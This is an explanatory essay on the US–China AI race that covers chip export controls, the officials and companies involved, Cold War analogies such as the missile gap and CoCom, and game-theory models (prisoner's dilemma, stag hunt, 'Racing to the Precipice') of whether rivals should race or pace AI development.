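# The AI race with China: Cold War comparisons, US policy and AI safety

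## The US–China contest over AI and the terms used for it

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many officials and executives in both countries treat the technology as a contest between the two states. People in Washington usually describe it as a race for a single prize, in which the loser has to live with the winner's lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Donald Trump said on 13 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) quotes the remark above a list of disputes over chips, copied models, robots and weapons. President Xi Jinping talks differently in public. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*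 (2026). But his government is also spending heavily so that Chinese companies can do without American chips, and his language alone is weak evidence of what China is competing for.

Public debate tends to mix up three questions about the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. The first is whether the idea is accurate, meaning that both countries want the same thing and there is a finish line. The second is whether the United States would be wise to act on it. The third is how it has already affected American safety rules, safety spending and the chip trade. A yes to the first question doesn't settle the second, because two states can be in a real race that both would do better to leave. The idea can also change policy even if it is inaccurate.

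### Models, chips and three companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that led the field last year may no longer qualify. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write, code or solve problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, so two people who both speak of "the race to AGI" may have different goals in mind.

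"Superintelligence" has also acquired a much looser official meaning. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American agencies adopted the phrase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) concerns "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", where "SI chips" are the processors usually called AI chips. In US government documents since that autumn, the phrase usually refers to AI in general.

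Developers use compute, or computing power, to train and run models. During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Answering users afterwards takes more computation. Both happen in data centres. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) described American sites that draw gigawatts of power and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He put the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, compared with the little over $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years.

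Most of the specialised chips in American data centres depend on three companies. Nvidia, in California, designs them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. None of the three is easy to replace, so a government that can decide whom they supply can limit everyone's access to compute. Washington has used this power with all three. It blocked the Chinese company Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC, got ASML's EUV machines kept out of China, and restricted what Nvidia may sell there. Chinese factories have to use older lithography machines and expose the same layer of a chip several times, which, as Chan explains, ruins more of the output and raises the cost of each working chip. Memory is a bottleneck too. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese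 firm CXMT produces is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

### The American side

Officials around Trump disagree about China. The White House set out its general approach in a July 2025 plan titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, the venture capitalist who helped write its AI policy and was for a time Trump's "AI czar", justified this approach by saying that the United States is only "six to nine months ahead of China" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*), so every month counts. Sacks also favoured selling China some American chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, by contrast, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead.

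Formal power over exports belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a government licence to go abroad and who gets one. Even there, it is not always clear who is in charge. When BIS restricted remote access (renting computing power in another country's data centres) in November 2026, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

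Members of Congress from both parties have pushed for stricter chip controls than the president has. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) lists a bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, which passed the Senate in October 2025 but was dropped from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition. It also lists a bill by the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons to extend the existing restrictions. In the House, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to have a formal way to block chip exports, modelled on its review of large arms sales. The House also has a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar.

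The companies in the debate have conflicting financial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known American AI laboratories, sell access to frontier models and compete with Chinese developers who charge far less. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts DeepSeek's price at $3.96 for an amount of generated text that costs $20 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The American laboratories gain if these rivals run short of chips, while Nvidia gains if the rivals can buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained on an earnings call in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to US industry", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

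Think tanks and non-profits supply much of the evidence that politicians and journalists use. The Brookings Institution published Chan's testimony, the Institute for Progress in Washington estimates where China's compute comes from, and GovAI employs researchers who study Chinese AI policy. Some also argue for a position. The presenter of the 80,000 Hours account, for example, openly argues that developers should make today's systems safe before building stronger ones, even if that slows them down.

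### The Chinese side

The Communist Party leadership under Xi, its general secretary, is at the top. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 national AI plan, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, drafts the five-year plans that set priorities for ministries and local governments. According to Chan, these programmes mainly aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, while China's military and security agencies pursue their own uses. The latest five-year plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls, above all in semiconductors. A new $138 billion state venture fund has robotics among its main targets.

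Private companies build the models, and they fall into two groups with very different finances. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are technology conglomerates that can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are start-ups. The Hindustan Times article describes them as unprofitable and says they must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to keep operating. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

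Most of these developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and adapt them. Developers from Japan to Africa build on these models, and Chan notes that Silicon Valley start-ups do too. The US government accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba of "industrial scale" distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips for its Kimi K3 model and using them remotely through Thailand. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government rejects both accusations and that Moonshot has not responded to the one about chips.

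Huawei designs the Ascend processors, China's main substitute for Nvidia's, and coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers that is trying to rebuild the whole supply chain inside the country. It depends on SMIC, a state-backed chipmaker with limited capacity. Huawei had roughly a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share in 2023.

### Dates, 2017 to December 2026

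China published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and October 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Trump let Nvidia sell China its modest H20 chip in the summer of 2025. That December he approved sales of the H200, which WBUR's *A strange turn in the AI chip race with China* (2026) describes as about six times as powerful, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the sales. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US rule on remote access to GPUs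 took effect the day they met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A few days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang says that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert any. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days, at Trump's urging, and members of two House committees questioned him in private on 1 December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami later that month.

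### What "China hawk" covers

A China hawk sees China as a strategic adversary that the United States should outcompete or contain. The term does not specify how, and in AI policy people use it for at least three programmes, two of which conflict on whether to sell chips to China.

Under a denial strategy, the United States keeps advanced chips, chipmaking tools and models from China. Supporters argue that with less compute, Chinese laboratories will train weaker models and the American lead will last longer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House select committee, argued in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) that even the H20 chip should stay under export controls, because frontier models need such chips and China could not yet make them in quantity. One objection is that a ban pushes China to make its own chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January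 2026 that China will do that whatever Washington decides, that it will take many years, and that American chips only help China in the meantime.

Supporters of a diffusion strategy want the world to run on American technology, so that other countries depend on it. Some would include China, arguing that a Chinese laboratory that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then has less money to catch up. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, defended the H20 sales on these grounds. In his remarks to Congress, Huang compared the matter with 5G networks and warned against ceding "AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. A diffusion strategy can also exclude China. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it also promised to promote the adoption of American technology around the world.

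The remaining programme is to outbuild China with few rules at home. Supporters argue that regulation slows American laboratories but not Chinese ones. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse traces this argument from a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to a 2025 proposal in which OpenAI asked for relief from state laws on the grounds that those laws could benefit China. Both had a direct interest in lighter regulation, Andreessen as an investor in technology companies.

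People combine these programmes in ways that the single word doesn't show. Amodei wants both denial and more regulation. He argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, so chip controls give them time for caution. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes that argument and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Krishnamoorthi combined denial with a form of outbuilding based on public investment in research, energy and manufacturing and easier legal immigration, rather than deregulation.

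Sacks took the opposite position on both issues, favoring few rules and supporting chip sales to China, except for Nvidia's latest generation. Woodhouse doubts this combination, asking how shipping H200s to China can be safe if light regulation could make the United States lose its lead. The two views are consistent if selling chips makes China dependent on them, but Sacks's position is vulnerable here because Beijing has itself restricted purchases of the H200. Huang also wanted the sales but did not believe in the race. He said in 2025 that he did not think it mattered in the end who got there first, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress a year later.

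When Mast and Sacks clashed in January 2026 over the bill to let Congress block chip exports, each side claimed to be tougher on China. The activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", arguing that a future Democratic House could use it to let sales go ahead. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had told Semafor in summer 2025 that both arguments made sense to him and that the country needed a permanent way to decide which chips an adversary may have. Trump has acted on all three programmes within a year. He approved the H200 sales, and his Commerce Department then closed off remote access. On 19 November 2026, the day that rule took effect, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

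## What the Cold War comparison says and how well it fits

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". According to the paper, people who use the phrase instead of a milder one such as "AI race" treat the other country as a threat to national security, grave enough to justify exceptional measures, and think about it in military terms. The phrase also invites comparison with the American–Soviet rivalry, but people have different episodes in mind, such as the atomic bomb, Sputnik, containment or the embargo on the Soviet bloc. These episodes suggest different policies, and it is possible to accept one comparison and reject the rest.

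### The Manhattan Project and Sputnik

The Manhattan Project was the secret US government programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for an equivalent programme to build AGI. The reasoning is that if one weapon will decide the contest, the state should gather the money and scientists to build it first.

Frontier AI resembles the Manhattan Project in its size and its need for scarce industrial inputs. But the government had to start the Manhattan Project because nobody else would have paid for a bomb, and companies are already paying for frontier AI. The government is mostly their customer. He and Heeks cite Pentagon contracts worth billions with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A state programme would also have no clear end point, because there is no agreed test for AGI comparable to setting off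 a bomb in the desert in 1945.

The Sputnik comparison refers to the public shock of 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* lists what followed: new science and engineering studies, financial aid for students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Lyndon Johnson held Senate hearings after the launch. Later, as president, he boasted in a telephone call published by the Miller Center that "we've got everything we asked for" in manned spaceflight.

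Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's January 2025 model "AI's Sputnik moment". Politicians in Washington spoke of a wake-up call, and technology executives vowed that America must win. The policy lesson of Sputnik is a surge of public spending, which fits the alarm of that month better than the economics, because American AI companies were hardly short of money. Days before the alarm, Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre partnership led by private companies, although its actual spending has lagged well behind that figure. American companies could also use DeepSeek's model, whereas they could not use Sputnik. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were offering the model to their customers within weeks.

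### Containment and CoCom

In 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a "Long Telegram" arguing that Soviet hostility came from the regime's own needs, so goodwill would not end it. This idea led to containment, the US policy of resisting Soviet expansion for as long as it took. Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, published a "Long Telegram" about China in 2024. In their 2026 article, he and Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, argue that American politicians were wrong to expect trade to liberalise China. They want Washington to keep advanced technology from Beijing and build up American and allied industry.

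Containment is awkward to combine with a race because it describes a contest with no end date. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby recalls a conversation from two or three years earlier with the head of a major AI laboratory. The executive told him that the chip controls could leak because they only had to slow China down for three or four years and then "we're done". Mallaby's guest, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's National Security Council, says that officials instead wanted the largest possible lead as a permanent policy, whether or not anyone reached AGI. McGuire's position is close to containment, while the executive was describing a short race. A government that believed the executive would accept sacrifices that make no sense over forty years.

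The comparison fits worst on trade. The American and Soviet economies had few ties. Nvidia, by contrast, wants to sell to China, and some American start-ups build on Chinese models. Measures that hurt Chinese companies therefore also hurt some American ones, and those companies can lobby against the measures.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on which goods to withhold from communist countries. Supporters of a denial strategy want allies to coordinate controls on chips and chipmaking tools in a similar way. The comparison fits well on the supply side because few countries make the tools. McGuire counts five companies, all American, Dutch or Japanese, that produce the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment, so a few friendly governments could together cut off most of the supply.

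The legal basis is different, though. CoCom's members had to agree with one another, whereas Washington now claims authority over any chip made with American technology, wherever the factory is. McGuire says the first Trump administration discovered this approach in 2020, when it cut Huawei off from TSMC. Washington can act without a committee's agreement but still needs its allies to tolerate the controls, and He and Heeks report that Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to support such measures fully. Dodge and Hochberg seem undecided. They call for coordination with allies, then say that only unilateral American denial is likely to work, along with "focused pressure" on those same allies. CoCom also dealt largely with goods that had to cross a border, while computing power can be used remotely. When McGuire recorded the podcast, he said that a Chinese laboratory could legally train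 a model on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud without importing the chips.

### The missile gap

The alarm after Sputnik soon turned into fear of a "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union would shortly have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The gap did not exist, but there were reasons to fear it. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, in August 1957. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) accepted the claim in a paper that June. The US defence secretary testified the same year that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

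An internal CIA history, which Bird and Bird reprint, compares the American forecasts of early 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

| Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established later | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast by the intelligence agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Forecast by the Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

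The agencies' estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of at least 35. They had watched missile tests and estimated how many missiles one or two factories could produce, but they had found no operational launch sites. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a programme as large as feared would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which was hard to refute because spy planes had not photographed large areas. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build very few of their first ICBM and wait for a better one. The first was cumbersome and used fuel that crews could not leave in it for long.

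Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. Later satellites covered more ground and showed that suspected launch sites were something else or barely begun. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax in the spring of 1961. Even so, a memorandum of 6 September, published by the State Department, gives a range from "a few" to 125 Soviet launchers for the middle of that year. Two weeks later the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 (*National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961, published by the State Department).

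The same document's forecast for mid-1963 was 75–125 launchers, and the true figure was 91. Analysts could predict quite well once they could count launchers, although the Air Force dissented again and expected about 250. A Soviet build-up did follow, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the force at 105–120 launchers in October 1963. Those who had warned that Moscow wanted a large missile force were probably right, but badly wrong about how soon it would have one.

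The United States had been building throughout. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest. By the time of Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, another 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes while it thought it was losing. The missile gap doesn't explain the whole arsenal, though, because the Soviet force grew too and the corrected estimate helped officials to rationalise weapons programmes in 1962 and 1963. The 1961 estimate already predicted that Soviet planners would react to the growing number of protected American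 missile sites. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) says McNamara's speech gave the best definition of this "action-reaction" pattern.

Budget interests strongly influenced the forecasts. In August 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, predicted that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy predicted 200. In an interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that the Air Force had misread very limited information and had not meant to mislead. In other words, sincere officials filled the gaps in the evidence in the way that suited them. Bird and Bird, who give the CIA much of the credit for finding the truth, have their own loyalty to the agency, as both are retired CIA analysts and their study was published under its name. The CIA's own forecast for 1963 was more than four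 times too high.

Estimates of Chinese AI have some of the same weaknesses. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, and Mallaby puts it at three to six. Such estimates depend on the number of smuggled chips, which nobody outside China can count, and on company claims that outsiders cannot check. DeepSeek reportedly trained its January 2025 model for under $6 million, but McGuire mentions private speculation that the cost was around $500 million. A count of China's chips also won't show what its leaders intend to do with them, just as factory capacity did not show how many missiles the Soviet leaders had decided to build.

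However, AI analysts can test the rival's product, which was impossible in 1960. Chinese companies publish most of their models, so it is hard to imagine a thirty-five-fold error about the released ones. Errors that large are more likely about what stays hidden, such as unreleased models and military systems. There, analysts have to prove an absence, as the CIA did, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. The missile gap is also only one case of misjudging a rival. DeepSeek surprised many American investors, which suggests that they had been underestimating China.

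### Four years with a nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those four years the United States was the only nuclear power, but it could not stop Moscow from installing communist governments across eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, draws on this precedent. He argues that Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years. If American companies built a superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, and the United States would lose its monopoly as it did with the bomb.

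Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the letter, agrees only in part. He thinks getting nuclear weapons second, third or fourth may not have mattered much during the Cold War, but that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had got the bomb first. So he thinks whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than the bomb and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

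This reading of the 1940s seems right to me, but it sets a demanding standard for anyone who wants to apply it now.

In 1945, the United States was fighting a total war and used its new weapon within weeks. In peacetime, the leading country has to be willing to exploit its lead before the lead runs out. People who expect AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage would answer that a four-year lead is very long for a technology that helps to improve itself. McGuire agrees that AI will speed up AI research and widen the gap, but he expects China to keep improving too, because distillation helps to narrow it. As American models improve, Chinese developers have better outputs to train on.

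### How AI differs from a weapon

A missile has one use, but Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help to design a protein in a single day, and an inspector would see no change. The United States and China are competing in computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which works like a stock of warheads. AI therefore has no real equivalent of the kind of count that ended the missile gap. Counting chips comes closest, but it leaves out how well people use them.

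Civilian uses also affect how much a lead matters. Mallaby argues that having better models for a few months may matter less than how quickly companies and armed forces adopt them. Adoption can involve clients' consent, security checks and complicated contracts. McGuire agrees about a short lead but says faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

Governments owned the missiles of the Cold War and did not hand out copies, whereas developers of open-weight models release copies they cannot take back. Mallaby warns that users can remove these models' safeguards and that nobody can switch the models off during an attack. Because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, they were able to cut off hackers who were using their models against targets in Mexico. But private ownership is also a difficulty because, Dodge and Hochberg conclude, a single company can now outdo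 states in offensive hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over the term

He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", all from 2024 or earlier, along with policy documents. Because they searched for that phrase, the review is a good guide to the arguments but doesn't reliably show how many scholars hold each view.

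Authors who accept the term start from AI's military value. AI has civilian and military uses, it is harder to contain within borders than missiles, and both countries' armed forces are investing in it. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy aims for "decisive superiority on the battlefield", while Chinese military writers speak of "intelligentized warfare". The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, which took its superiority for granted and was overtaken in the age of the aircraft carrier. A smaller group thinks some of the security fears are genuine but objects to the conclusions people draw from them.

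Those who reject the term often say it exaggerates China's strength. One author counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. This argument has weakened since DeepSeek's release in 2025, but the review's cut-off date is too early to show by how much. Other critics focus on who benefits, and accuse Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI, of warning Washington about China while seeking investments in Chinese AI. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

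Critics also object to the comparison's consequences. Jinghan Zeng argues that Beijing also presents AI as a security matter, to mobilise local governments and companies, and that each country's rhetoric reinforces the other's. The Chinese government officially rejects talk of a new cold war, but He and Heeks suggest that its complaints about America's "cold war mentality" have probably made the idea more popular. Their own main objection is that the comparison divides the world into two sides. South Korea, for instance, is promoting its own "sovereign AI" to countries that do not want to depend on either power.

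Among hawks, Dodge and Hochberg make the most direct recent use of Cold War history, though they defend only one lesson from it, that agreements with a determined adversary fail. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty on AI, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind, so any general slowdown would help it catch up. Their precedents are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet cheating on arms control, and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Conflicts of interest are relevant here too. Hochberg comes from the chip industry, and the authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the middle section, which recommends the kind of chip controls that Anthropic's chief executive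 favours.

Their case against counting AI like missiles is persuasive, but it weakens the parallel with Soviet arms control, which covered things that inspectors and satellites could count. The Versailles example supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was rearming but lacked the will to act, so neither better verification nor the absence of a treaty would have helped.

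## Race, arms race and security dilemma: definitions and a model

A race in the strict sense has a finish line, and the prize goes to whoever crosses it first. The contest to put a person on the Moon was close to this. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House says America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI has no moment comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. They also note that AI developers, unlike runners, help their rivals advance. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later.

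An arms race is a competition in which each state expands its military power in response to the other. It has no finish line, so a state that is ahead must keep spending to stay ahead. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win one permanently is to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They want politicians who promise victory to say openly whether this is what they mean.

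Economic rivalry is competition for customers, investment and skilled workers. Both sides can gain from it, and a company that loses a market can return with a better product. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of cars. Cars matter to the economy, and engines also power tanks, but no American car policy aims at "winning the car race" against China.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Two states that only want to be left alone can end up in an arms race because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. An arms race can also start because one state wants to expand, and then reassuring it achieves little. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the tools for each look alike.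 Offensive and defensive AI tools are often hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

### Chatbots, targeting systems and AI researchers

Companies that sell chatbots are in an economic rivalry. Users switch between models on cost and convenience, and the laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it and can let the first company keep the market, but they concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether lasting advantages could still emerge. Chatbot revenue also helps to pay for the next model, which may have military uses. This gives governments a reason to care about the market, but it doesn't turn the rivalry into a race with a finish line.

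Systems that select targets for drones are part of an arms race, because each side's improvement gives the other a reason to improve its own. Russia and Ukraine already deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Other states usually copy a successful weapon, so speed may win a battle without securing a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft are an exception. The lead in them has lasted for decades because building them takes factories and know-how that nobody can download. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races among many countries, because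 AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

The competition to build an AI that speeds up AI research is the best candidate for a true race. If each generation of models builds the next one faster, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up, which would be the finish line. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described AI at the time as many competitions with changing leaders, and asked whether a race to AGI would instead leave "no room for many winners".

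Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, because adding computing power has brought steadily smaller gains, and they expect chips and electricity to limit progress. The point about computing power seems weaker here, since AI researchers would also be looking for better methods. Even exponential improvement would not by itself create a finish line. Two sides that improve at the same exponential rate stay the same number of months apart, although the absolute gap between them widens. The leader wins only if it can do something decisive during those months. Dan Wang doubts that it can, and in the letter that the Lowy Institute quotes, he prefers to talk about winning "the AI future".

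### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether two rivals can cooperate depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. In this model, each government can either race or pace itself, which means going slowly enough to keep its systems safe. The tables below rank each government's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to race while the other paces itself.

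| Prisoner's dilemma | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by pacing themselves. Assurance doesn't solve this, because Washington would still gain by racing even if Beijing proved that it was going to pace itself. Cooperation requires something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections with penalties, or a long relationship in which a government that cheats loses the other's future cooperation.

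The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In a stag hunt model of AI, both governments prefer mutual pacing to any other outcome.

| Stag hunt | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so both governments can get stuck racing. But a government that is confident that the other will pace itself does best to pace itself too. Assurance is therefore enough for cooperation without punishment, though the assurance may have to be very strong. If the numbers measure how good the outcomes are, a government should pace itself when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If being left behind were worth −7 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 90% sure.

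*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that assumption partly on the grounds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI competition is more like a stag hunt, because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it and both would suffer from an escalation that began with a misjudgement. They are right that many countries can share a model, but only one can be ahead, so a government that values being ahead above everything else could share models and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

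The danger of the technology itself is the best reason to prefer mutual pacing to racing while the other side holds back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which an unsafe player loses everything if a disaster happens, but otherwise earns more than by playing safe, whatever the opponent does. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. If no disaster happens, a player who is always unsafe can expect 121.6 points against a safe opponent, who gets 5.4, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each.

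With a 20% risk of disaster, being unsafe against a safe opponent is worth about 97 points, well above the 59 for also being safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 70% risk it is worth only about 36, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The change comes at 51.5%. Above 92.1%, safety is the better choice even against an unsafe opponent. Below about 13%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. These percentages come from an invented game and are not estimates for AI. But they suggest that hawks and critics who disagree about which game the United States is in may actually disagree about how dangerous AI is. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drove players to unsafe development, which is a reason to be wary of any policy that relies on the weaker side's patience.

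### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much safety a competitor would give up to win. The report is about teams of developers, but people also apply its reasoning to states.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works, so a level of 0.25 means a 75% chance of disaster.

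A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

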